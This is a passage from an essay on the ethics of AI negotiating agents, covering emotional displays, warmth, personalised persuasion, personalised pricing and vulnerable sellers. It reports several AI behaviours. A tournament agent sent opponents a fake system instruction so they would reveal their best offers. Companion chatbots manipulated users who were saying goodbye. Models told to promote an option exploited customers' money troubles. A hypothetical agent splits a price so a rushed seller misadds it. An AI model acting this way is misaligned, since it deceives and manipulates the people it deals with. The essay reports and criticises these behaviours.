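These students thought they were seeing the buyer's private feelings, whereas an agent writes every message for the counterparty to read. A third experiment, with 77 students, added messages that the buyer knowingly sent. When the private notes were happy, students demanded an average of 522 points if the messages were angry and 541 if they were happy, so angry messages gained the buyer little when students had reason to think the anger was fake. The researchers also stopped every negotiation after six rounds, so they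 could measure how much people conceded to an angry buyer, but not how often the anger would have prevented a deal.

### Faked anger and angry software

Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013) compared faked anger with real anger in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*. In one experiment, people selling a car watched a video of a potential buyer. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real*, the sellers asked for more after fake anger than after a neutral video, and for less after real anger. Real anger made the buyer seem tough, while fake anger made people trust him less. An AI agent negotiating by text has no face or voice that could reveal its anger as fake.

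Showing anger can also hurt a negotiator after the deal. Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef, in *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, found that negotiators with equal power conceded to angry opponents and then covertly sabotaged them, because they felt mistreated. In the four studies of *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, faking anger gained little in the negotiation and made the other side less reliable in carrying out the deal. The car's owner might accept $8,500 and then not bother to look for the spare key. As with extreme first offers, though, someone buying one car from a stranger has less to lose than a firm with regular suppliers.

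In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) repeated the phone negotiation with 150 people who knew they were facing computer agents. The analysis left out 24 who reached a deal early. The rest conceded an average of 151 points to angry agents, 100 to neutral ones and 48 to happy ones. Typed complaints and an animated face had similar effects. Only the difference between angry and happy agents was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that anger works better than a neutral manner.

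The researchers later acknowledged that some participants may have been unsure whether a person was behind the agent, which had a name such as Ethan. In *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2013), they told some of the 78 participants that another person controlled the face on the screen and told the rest that a program did. In fact, a program made the same offers to everyone. People conceded significantly more to an angry face than to a neutral one only when they thought a person controlled it.

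With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also used a scripted program much cruder than a current language model, which can tailor a complaint to what the person has just written. Still, if anger works better when people think the agent is human, a developer who wants an agent to use anger has a reason to hide that it is software. Alibaba's assistant Qwen already poses as an ordinary customer when it haggles.

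### Warm and ruthless agents

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues tested warmth and aggression on a much larger scale, but only between AI agents. Their online competition in February 2025 drew entrants from more than 40 countries. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes how each entrant wrote instructions for an agent and refined them by having the agent bargain over a used lamp. The agents then met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers scored each agent on the value it created jointly, the value it claimed for itself, the impression it made on its counterparts, and its efficiency.

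Warm agents generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, largely because they reached more deals, though aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms. One agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim any value.

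*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found a similar trade-off when researchers told AI agents to express particular emotions. Across five language models, angry buyers got larger concessions but rarely reached agreement, while happy buyers made the most deals but got smaller concessions.

These results may not apply to people, for several reasons. An owner with a bill due on Friday may have to put up with rudeness because they need the money, while an AI agent has no bills to pay. Curhan said that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. The entrants also wrote their own instructions, so the warm agents may have been better designed in other ways. Finally, some tactics work only on software. One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one. The car's owner would probably find such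 a message strange.

Warmth did well in the competition, but Van Kleef's happy buyers did badly because they were happy with the *offer*, which suggested to the seller that they might accept worse terms. Friendliness towards the seller doesn't suggest this. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) studied this difference after noting that earlier findings conflicted. According to de Melo and colleagues' summary of the study, displayed emotion had its usual effect on concessions when people directed it at the offer, but not when they directed it at the person. The agent can therefore tell the owner that she has been a pleasure to deal with while it refuses $9,000, but telling her that $9,000 is a wonderful price would probably cost the buyer money.

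### Appeals to people who are leaving

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, provide evidence that emotional appeals from software can change what people do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. One, a wellness app, never replied manipulatively. The other five did so 37 per cent of the time on average, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

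The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When Jessie simply wished them well, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When Jessie wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60. When Jessie pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them to stay, they sent 0.93.

People answered the teaser out of curiosity, while the other messages made some of them angry enough to argue. Guilt did not explain the effect, even for the pleading message. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough," and many others were also polite.

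The participants were not negotiating, and they gave up a minute or two rather than money. But the car's owner relies on being able to walk away, and these messages arrived just as people were trying to leave. If she writes that she is taking the dealer's offer and the agent has a better one, it may answer, "Before you go, there's one more thing." If it has nothing new, it is only exploiting her curiosity to keep her in the conversation.

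### What would make "I'm disappointed" accurate?

Anthropic's rules for its models allow appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Accuracy is easy to define for a claim about another car, but harder to define when an agent writes "I'm disappointed" or pleads for its client.

Suppose the buyer really is out of work and needs the car for interviews. A message saying so is a *true report of hardship*. It doesn't change what the car is worth, but the owner may care who gets it, just as people sometimes sell cheaply to a neighbour or a student. Sympathy is an appropriate response, and she might be glad on reflection that she gave him a discount.

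The report could still mislead her by suggesting that he can't pay much more. If he has savings and would pay up to $10,000, leaving out the savings makes the report a half-truth. The agent also needs his permission to tell a stranger about his job. It should mention his situation only once, because repeating it, like repeating her overdue bill, would add pressure but no information.

A *stock phrase* such as "I'm afraid $9,000 is too much" doesn't express fear, and nobody thinks it does. To test whether a phrase is only a stock phrase, a developer can delete it and ask whether the owner would respond differently. "I'm disappointed" may well fail this test. De Melo and colleagues cite research in which people conceded more to opponents who showed disappointment or worry, so the words could lower the price even if the developer meant them as a courtesy.

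The hardest case is a simulated feeling used for leverage. Suppose a buyer's agent writes to the seller, "I'm really disappointed. I thought we understood each other." The buyer may not know about the seller's latest offer, so the message doesn't report his feelings. It could be true only if the agent were disappointed. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings, but the message is objectionable even without an answer to that question.

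When a person is disappointed by an offer, the owner learns that it fell short of what he hoped for, but she learns nothing from an agent that would express the same disappointment at $9,400, $8,900 or $8,600. The programs in the phone experiments behaved this way, complaining or rejoicing on a fixed schedule whatever people offered. Antos, de Melo and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, found that displayed emotion had little influence on bargaining when it carried no useful new information. This is somewhat reassuring, but the owner sees only her own conversation and can't tell how the agent would have answered a different offer.

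The agent can give the seller the information without feigning emotion: "He hoped to pay about $8,500, so $9,400 is well above what he had in mind." It may also pass on a feeling the buyer really has. If she agreed to $8,900 yesterday and now wants $9,200, "He's annoyed that the price went up after you'd agreed" is accurate if he is annoyed, and relevant because she went back on her word.

An agent should not simulate feelings to get a better price. A defender might reply that human salespeople routinely fake feelings and few people call them liars, but customers are familiar with salespeople and can watch their faces, whereas the owner is as unfamiliar with software's displays of feeling as with its bluffs. The agent's show of disappointment will probably help the buyer only if she mistakes it for real feeling. Telling her that the agent is software may not be enough, since people knew that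 Jessie was a chatbot and many still treated its pleading with courtesy.

### Can warmth that helps both sides be objectionable?

Another agent in Vaccaro's competition, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to put rapport above everything else ("You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist") but also to use everything it learned from listening to extract as much value as possible. It was good at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value, and it left its counterparts satisfied.

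Such an agent could benefit the car's owner and still wrong her, as some invented figures show. Suppose a cold agent would settle at $8,800 but offend her into leaving one time in four. Her average gain would be $600 and the buyer's $900. A therapist-like agent always reaches a deal, but it asks so kindly about her week that she admits she is dreading a bill due Friday. It then holds out for $8,650, so she gains $650 and the buyer $1,350, both more than with the cold agent.

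The therapist-like agent should be compared with a friendly agent that never drew out her worries, not with the cold agent. The friendly agent might have settled at $8,900. She would then have gained $900 and the buyer $1,100, which is more than the cold agent won for him. Warmth made both of them better off, but the therapist-like agent took another $250 from her by using what she had confided. This is objectionable even if the agent is equally kind to everyone and doesn't tailor its messages to her character.

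A negotiator may normally use what the other side reveals. If the owner had mentioned the bill while fully aware that she was bargaining against the agent, the buyer could fairly have held firm. But the agent behaved like a confidant, so she confided in it. When she begins to do so, the agent should remind her that it works for the buyer and that she needn't tell it anything personal. Some sellers will then say less, so the agent may learn less about what they want. It can still ask the owner directly whether she would like to keep the car for another two weeks, and find the late handover that benefits both her and the buyer.

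## Tailoring tactics to a person's inferred psychology

*Personalised persuasion* means choosing arguments or tactics to fit what the persuader knows or infers about one person. The therapist-like agent was equally kind to everyone, but a different agent might first infer what each seller is like, then be warm to one, brisk with another and alarming to a third.

### Building a profile

Suppose the agent tries this on the car's owner. It reads her advertisement, her messages and anything she has posted publicly under the same name. From these it estimates her priorities, her personality and the lowest price she would accept. It then picks a tactic, sends a message and revises its estimates after each reply.

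The agent can use ordinary probability to revise its estimate of the seller's limit, the lowest price she will accept. Say it starts by treating $8,000, $8,500 and $9,000 as equally likely. It asks whether she would consider an offer in the low $8,000s, and within a minute she asks how soon the buyer could pay. From past sales, the agent estimates that 60 per cent of sellers with a limit of $8,000 reply this eagerly, compared with 30 per cent at $8,500 and 10 per cent at $9,000. Since the three limits were equally likely beforehand, their new probabilities are also 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

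If the agent now makes one final offer, which she accepts if it meets her limit, the buyer (who values the car at $10,000) can expect these average gains:

| Final offer | Average gain before her reply | Average gain after it |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $667 | $1,200 |
| $8,500 | $1,000 | $1,350 |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Before she replied, $8,500 and $9,000 were equally good offers for him. Her eager reply made $8,500 clearly better, which may cost her $500.

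Researchers have built the parts of such a system. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes ChargingBoul, a program that classifies opponents by their bidding patterns and adapts its strategy. *UP-NRPA* (2026) describes a method that plans moves in a price negotiation from a "user portrait" of the other side. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on someone's behalf, includes opponents that probe for the person's limit or invent pretexts for asking sensitive questions.

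### How much text gives away

Language models are good at inferring facts about people. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), models read real Reddit profiles and inferred attributes such as location, income and sex with up to 85 per cent accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of using human readers.

Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists often describe it with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional experiences. The correlation between the models' estimates and people's own questionnaire answers never exceeded 0.27. When one model saw only about 100 words of each interview, most of the correlations fell below 0.06. A few messages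 in a negotiation over a car are about that long and much less personal.

Asking the right questions helps an agent infer personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot about subjects such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The correlations between estimated and measured traits ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. Even at 0.58, the estimates account for only about a third of the differences between people. A seller would probably also wonder why a buyer wanted to hear about her mistakes, though she might discuss them with an agent that behaved like a confidant.

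These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge people more accurately. But an agent can know someone's personality without knowing which mistakes she will make. Takenami and colleagues note that studies of people disagree about whether personality predicts susceptibility to anchoring, and they found no significant link among their simulated buyers. Suppose an estimate from text correlates 0.3 with a trait, and the trait correlates 0.2 (an invented figure) with susceptibility to anchoring. If the text gives no other clue to susceptibility, the estimate correlates with it at only 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

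An agent can find a seller's weaknesses more easily by trying different tactics than by inferring her personality. If she drops her price by $200 after a deadline and by nothing after a compliment, the agent has learned to set deadlines without needing to know whether she is neurotic.

### Wants, position and weaknesses

The most important consideration in judging a profile is how the agent uses it. The agent may learn what the owner wants from a deal, how strong her position is, or which errors she tends to make.

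Her *wants* are the terms she would value. She may want to keep the car for two more weeks, sell to someone who won't scrap it, or settle everything in one phone call. An agent that knows this can offer her a better deal, and sometimes the buyer has to give up little to do so.

Her *position* is how well she would do without this buyer. If her advertisement has been up for six weeks and she has cut the price twice, other buyers are probably scarce, and the agent can hold at $8,500 with more confidence. The agent's knowledge works against her, but if she accepts, she is responding correctly to alternatives that really are poor.

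A person's *weaknesses* are errors she tends to make by her own standards. For example, she may fixate on the largest number in a message, or give in whenever she fears she has been rude. An agent that chooses tactics to trigger these errors gets a price that neither her wants nor her alternatives explain.

Tailoring an offer to what a person wants is good negotiating. Taking advantage of her weak bargaining position is hard bargaining, although some people think it unfair to use another person's need against them. Choosing a tactic because it is likely to lead her into a mistake is manipulation.

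An agent can use the same trait for any of these purposes. Suppose it infers that the owner hates conflict. It could make a decent offer quickly to spare her the haggling. It could hold firm, expecting her to settle early. Or it could write as though each refusal had hurt someone, so that she gives way out of embarrassment. A rule that forbade the agent to notice her dislike of conflict would prevent the considerate use as well as the manipulative one.

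### A seller who must move by Friday

The distinction is harder to apply when one fact bears on all three. Suppose the owner is leaving on Friday for a job abroad. With more time, she would have waited for another private buyer and accepted no less than $8,600. Now her only alternative is the dealer's $8,000 offer.

She needs the car until she leaves, so the agent offers to have the buyer collect it at the airport. This saves her $150 on a hire car and costs him $30, which raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,120.

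The agent also holds its price at $8,300, which she would have refused without the deadline. She may resent this, but a calm and well-informed person in her place would prefer $8,300 to $8,000.

Now suppose that on Thursday night another buyer offers her $8,400. Her replies to the agent have become short and full of typing errors, and it infers that she is too busy packing to check sums. It offers "$8,700, less $300 for the inspection and $200 for the transfer". She notices the $8,700 and accepts, though the total is $8,200, which is $200 less than the other buyer offered. The agent disclosed every figure, but it chose that format because it expected her not to add them up.

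If the agent had to give the seller its reason each time, she would be pleased to hear, "He'll meet you at the airport because you need the car until then." She would be annoyed to hear, "We're staying at $8,300 because you have to sell by Friday," but she would still have to sell by Friday. If the agent said, "I've split up the price because you seem too busy to add it up," she would add it up, and the tactic would no longer work.

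A deadline that weakens the seller's position also makes her more likely to make mistakes, so an agent that only meant to hold firm may also profit from her haste. It can largely avoid this by making its offer early in the week, as a single net figure. Any advantage the buyer then gets from the Friday deadline comes mostly from her lack of alternatives.

### Does tailoring work?

The best-known evidence comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher when they faced GPT-4 with this information than when they faced a person without it.

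That comparison changes both the debater and the information. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that finding in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The information raised the odds by an estimated 49 per cent, but the margin of error runs from just below zero to 128 per cent, so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all.

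Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a much larger sample. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation, which drew on people's stated views and their reasons for them, and sometimes on demographic details too, added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence mattered more, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. (The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.)

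Tailoring works better in fixed messages, which readers can't answer, but the results are still mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues with 1,788 people, in which tailored ChatGPT messages about exercise, the environment and charity influenced people more than untailored ones. In Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, about 1,300 people in two experiments could give part of a ten-cent bonus to charities. Appeals that matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity increased donations in one experiment, while appeals written for the wrong kind of reader reduced them in the other.

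Evidence from selling is thinner. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Ads* that people liked AI-written and human-written advertisements about equally when the advertisements fitted the reader's personality. When the advertisements relied on general appeals, such as authority or popularity, people preferred the AI's version 59 per cent of the time, so the AI's advantage over human writers didn't come from tailoring.

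The study closest to a real sale is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They had 2,012 people choose an e-book, and secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. With an ordinary search page, 22 per cent of people chose a promoted book. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61 per cent did. The chatbots often presented a promoted book as a match for the particular reader, and this was associated with success. But the experiment didn't control when the chatbots did this, so we can't tell whether it caused the sale. Criticising the other books was more strongly associated with success.

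The evidence on tailoring in negotiation comes from simulations with AI on both sides, and it shows little benefit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, warranty and colour. Agents that received a ranked list of the other side's priorities understood it well. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* also notes that AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they know. The car-purchase study used models from 2025, so newer agents may have overcome this weakness.

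Simulations can also exaggerate the value of a profile. The simulated sellers in *UP-NRPA* were told to follow an assigned persona strictly, but real people are less consistent.

The findings differ partly because researchers compare tailoring with different things. A chatbot that responds to what a person writes is already adapting to her, so a profile adds little, whereas a fixed advertisement can't adapt at all. The kind of information may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) discusses the suggestion that age and politics are too crude, and that personality or moral values would work better. That can't fully explain the differences, since the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had people's own reasons for their views and still gained little. Most of these studies also used accurate questionnaire answers. An agent that has to guess a person's psychology will sometimes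 be wrong, and Caffier and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatched message can backfire.

An agent can also tailor a price more precisely than a political argument. Knowing a voter's age does little to help it predict which argument will persuade her, but if it knows the lowest price a seller will accept, it knows almost exactly how little it can offer. Any financial gain from tailoring may therefore come mostly from knowing people's bargaining positions.

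### When each customer gets a different price

Personalised pricing uses that knowledge directly. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), the economists Dubé and Misra measured its effects by working with ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment website that charged small employers $99 a month. In 2015 the company quoted new customers random prices of up to $399. Dubé and Misra used the responses of nearly 7,900 firms to estimate what different firms would pay, based on details the firms gave when they registered, such as their state and the job they were advertising.

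| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected share who subscribe | Expected revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalised prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |

Personalised prices would raise profit by 19 per cent over the best single price, $327. The customers' total surplus would fall, but more than 60 per cent of them would pay less than that price. The firms willing to pay most, which tended to be larger, would bear the losses.

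A second experiment tested the personalised prices, capped at $499, on new customers. Personalised pricing brought in $41.59 per potential customer, against $37.79 at a single price of $249. The margins of error overlap, but both figures were close to the model's predictions.

Whether customers gained depends on the price they would otherwise have paid. Most were better off than they would have been at $327, but every personalised price in the model was above the original $99. A company that defends tailoring by saying that most people benefit needs to specify the baseline.

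The gain for smaller customers may also be reversed in the car sale, where the agent is buying. ZipRecruiter was selling, so firms that would pay little got low prices. A buyer that tailors its offers pays least to the people who would accept least, and they often include those who most need the money.

Results alone also can't show whether the tailoring was manipulative. ZipRecruiter estimated what each firm would pay and quoted a price that the firm could refuse. It could also have raised profit by identifying firms that forget to cancel subscriptions, and the accounts might have looked the same. To tell these cases apart, we have to know what the company inferred and how it used the inference. Prices matter to whether a practice is fair overall, but a customer who was tricked has a complaint even if most others paid less.

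### Good negotiators have always read people

Defenders of tailoring can point out that skilled negotiators have always done it. An estate agent notices which couple has already chosen a room for the baby, and nobody expects him to ignore it. A negotiator who treated everyone alike would miss trades such as a late handover. A language model could hardly avoid adapting anyway, since each reply depends on what the other person has written.

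This is a good defence of learning what people want, and a reasonable defence of judging their position, but it does little to justify what the agent did when it split up the price. Most of us would call a salesman a cheat if he noticed that a customer couldn't do percentages and built his offer around that, even though he would be reading people too.

Software also makes tailoring harder to notice. In person, the owner would know the buyer was watching her face, but she may not guess that an agent is studying her typing errors. In the e-book experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any steering by chatbots simply told to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot data on people's heart rates and pupils, and people rated it 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. The study had only 24 participants, and the data may not explain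 the whole difference because the chatbot also received extra instructions to adapt its tone.

Telling people about the tailoring is a weak remedy. The gap in Wei and colleagues' study shrank to 0.3 points after people learned about the sensors, but that part always came later in the session, when people may have been tired of the chatbot. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. The matched advertisements were still more persuasive. Practice at self-reflection may help more. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, found that filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points better at spotting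 advertisements aimed at them, though people who spot a tactic may still be swayed by it.

The agent may keep its estimate of the owner's limit secret, but tactics that work only because she doesn't know why the agent chose them are objectionable.

Small effects add up when an agent negotiates with many people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found only a small benefit from matching political messages to personality, but estimated that matching could persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. Similarly, an agent that gained an average of $20 per negotiation by exploiting sellers' mistakes would take $20 million over a million negotiations. A dishonest salesman would never meet that many people or be able to learn from all their reactions.

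Privacy is a separate objection that applies even when the agent is used only to learn someone's position. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that compile profiles of Reddit users from their posts. The researchers then used the inferred details as search filters on LinkedIn to narrow down some users' identities. Being careful offers limited protection because, according to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove names and cities from text do poorly against indirect clues, such as a landmark that gives away the city.

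A human buyer could read the seller's old posts too, but few would spend an evening doing that to save $200. An agent can do it for every seller in seconds, so it should rely on her advertisement, ordinary market information and what she knowingly tells it. If she mentions that she is leaving on Friday, the agent may use that, but it shouldn't search her posts for signs that she is packing.

This limit may not get people better prices. In some of Dubé and Misra's simulations, customers ended up with even less surplus when the company had less information about them. The reason for the limit is that people who advertise a car haven't invited the buyer to investigate their lives.

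A ban on exploiting weaknesses would be difficult to enforce by inspecting an agent's profiles of people, because the agent can learn which messages work on whom without labelling anything a weakness. A developer could instead test the agent on two simulated sellers who have the same preferences, lowest acceptable price and deadline, but only one of whom checks the arithmetic. The agent may use its inference that the other seller doesn't check to explain its offer to her more carefully, but it shouldn't give her a worse deal.

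## Recognising and accommodating vulnerable people

Suppose the car belonged to the owner's husband, who died three weeks ago, and she still owes $1,200 on it. The agent offers $8,500 and mentions that she would have to pay off the loan. She replies that the sale will be a relief "once you've paid off the loan". She has misread the offer, which would leave her with $7,300 after she paid the loan herself. The dealer has offered $8,000 and would pay off the loan, so hard bargaining could not have pushed her below that price. Because of her mistake, she is about to accept $700 less.

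A *vulnerable counterparty* is someone whose condition or circumstances make them much less able than usual to protect their interests in the deal. The owner probably fits this definition now, though she might not have a month ago.

### A trait or a situation

One view treats vulnerability as a trait of certain groups. European consumer law, for example, singles out people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". This tells a trader in advance whom to be careful with, but it works poorly in the car sale. The rule doesn't cover the owner if she is 45 and healthy, but it may cover an 80-year-old retired car dealer who could easily outbargain the agent. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics also find the approach stigmatising and patronising.

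The rival view is that vulnerability is a situation anyone can be in, because of something such as debt, grief or a language barrier. Helberger and colleagues go further and argue that digital markets can make almost anyone vulnerable, because firms collect data on people, adjust what each person sees and keep testing what works. They distinguish *dispositional* vulnerability, which is potential, from *occurrent* vulnerability, which has arisen. The owner may always have been inclined to give way late at night, but this did her no harm until she met an agent that could learn it and write to her at midnight. Dependence on a platform can also make people vulnerable, since a trader whose customers and ratings are all on one marketplace can't easily walk away from that marketplace's agent.

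Critics reply that a definition covering everyone hides the people who need the most help. Helberger and colleagues accept that people differ in vulnerability, but an agent still has to decide whom to treat differently. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has the same difficulty. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes vulnerability as a "spectrum of risk" and reports that 53 per cent of adults showed some characteristic of it in October 2020, during the pandemic. A firm can't give special treatment to half its customers, but it can improve how it treats everyone.

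It helps to ask what someone is vulnerable to. *When the Internet Gets Under Our Skin* summarises five kinds of vulnerability that the legal scholar Peter Cartwright identified in financial markets. In a car sale, a seller might struggle to understand the terms (*information*), give in easily to a pushy buyer (*pressure*), have few other buyers (*supply*), be unable to pursue a claim if something went wrong (*redress*), or be harmed more than most by a low price (*impact*). Plainer language helps a seller who struggles with the terms, but not one whose only problem is a lack of other buyers.

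An agent should therefore judge vulnerability by the seller's situation and treat membership of a group as weak evidence. The idea that anyone can become vulnerable is more useful to developers, because it gives them a reason to build some protections into every negotiation.

### The Amadios' kitchen

Courts have had to decide when a weakness is serious enough to undo a deal. Australia's High Court decided the leading Australian case, *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, in 1983. Vincenzo Amadio's building company couldn't pay its debts, and the bank had helped him hide this by choosing which of the company's cheques to honour. The bank agreed to a larger overdraft if his parents guaranteed the company's debts and mortgaged a property they owned.

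The parents were 76 and 71, had little education and could read little English. Their son told them that they were risking about $50,000 for six months. The bank's manager brought the papers to their kitchen while Mr Amadio was reading the newspaper and his wife was washing dishes. When Mr Amadio said that the mortgage was for six months, the manager told him that it had no time limit, but did not mention that the amount was also unlimited. They signed, the company failed, and the bank demanded nearly $240,000.

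The High Court set the mortgage aside. Three of the five judges found that the bank had acted unconscionably, and Justice Mason's reasoning sets out three conditions:

1. One party is under a *special disadvantage*, meaning that some condition or circumstance seriously affects her ability to judge her own best interests.
2. The stronger party knows this, or knows facts that would make any reasonable person suspect it.
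3. The stronger party takes unfair advantage of it by making the deal.

Mason included the word "special" to make clear that unequal bargaining power was not enough. Justice Deane added that once the weaker party's disability is sufficiently evident, the stronger party has to show that the deal was fair. Chief Justice Gibbs thought the mortgage invalid because the bank had concealed important facts. He did not think the bank had exploited the parents' age or poor English, since it had relied on their son to explain the papers. Mason answered that the son badly needed his parents' signatures, so the bank had good reason to doubt his explanation.

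Mason also thought the remark about six months should have alerted the manager that the son had not explained the deal properly. The car owner's remark about the loan gives the agent a similar warning.

A related doctrine, *undue influence*, applies when someone has overborne the weaker party's will, so that her consent isn't really her own. Unconscionable dealing concerns how the stronger party used her disadvantage, and it can occur even if she decided for herself. If the owner's nephew stood over her and dictated her replies, the undue influence would be his, but an agent that noticed and hurried to close the sale might be acting unconscionably.

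These doctrines don't protect people from every weakness. The High Court later unanimously rejected the claim of Harry Kakavas, a gambler who argued that a casino had knowingly exploited his pathological interest in gambling.

A principal can't escape responsibility by arranging not to learn about a person's vulnerability. In *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd & Ors* (2022), the High Court of Australia considered the case of an unemployed man who gave lenders a guarantee secured on three properties. The lenders dealt with him through an intermediary, under a system that, according to the court's notes on the case, included a "deliberate intention to avoid receipt of information" about borrowers' circumstances. The court unanimously found that the lenders had acted unconscionably, because their agent understood enough about his vulnerability and the danger of the loan. By the same reasoning, a developer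 who stopped an AI negotiator from reacting to signs of confusion would not make the resulting deals any fairer.

### What an agent can notice

The remark about the loan is an especially useful cue because it reveals a mistake about the deal itself, whose cause the agent doesn't have to guess. Other good cues include accepting an offer the agent has withdrawn, repeatedly asking a question it has answered, and saying outright that she is ill or can't follow the paperwork. Short replies and typing errors are poor cues because they also fit someone who is busy or writing in a second language. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's models not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The same caution makes sense for illness and grief.

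Many people won't volunteer that they are vulnerable. Only four in ten vulnerable customers told the FCA's researchers that they had disclosed their needs to their bank or other financial firm, according to CMS's *FCA* (2025). Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025) mentions embarrassment and fear of being treated differently as reasons. A seller has a further reason not to disclose their needs, because the agent works for the other side. Disclosure may not be enough either. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that language models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, however those users disclosed their circumstances.

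On the telephone, an agent can also use the caller's voice to recognise vulnerability. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 AI systems that listen to callers and then choose an action. Each of the 183 scenarios kept the caller's words the same and changed only the sound. In one, a debtor offers forty dollars and says it is everything they have until Friday. If the caller is sobbing, the right response is to start a hardship review instead of taking the payment. When the sound indicated a need for protection, the systems still carried out the routine request 41 per cent of the time. They overreacted to 12 per cent of ordinary calls.

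The four leading systems recognised most cues about as often as human volunteers did, but they often failed to act on them. When they heard acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they followed the words alone only 6 per cent of the time, but this rose to 52 per cent for quieter states, such as confusion and resignation. On emotional calls, they did clearly better than a system working from a transcript only when their instructions stated the relevant rule. Most of the voices were synthetic, and Mangla chose these finer comparisons after seeing the data. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that an agent able to hear confusion will respond appropriately.

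An agent that notices a person's vulnerability may exploit it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play assistants advising a company's customers. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

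Fourteen of the models pushed the option they had been told to promote, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The researchers compared customers who said money was extremely tight with customers who said it was not an issue. Among the nine open-source models, telling the model to promote an option increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for the customers short of money. For the newest Gemini model tested, the difference was 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the assigned option, which suggests that developers can prevent the behaviour.

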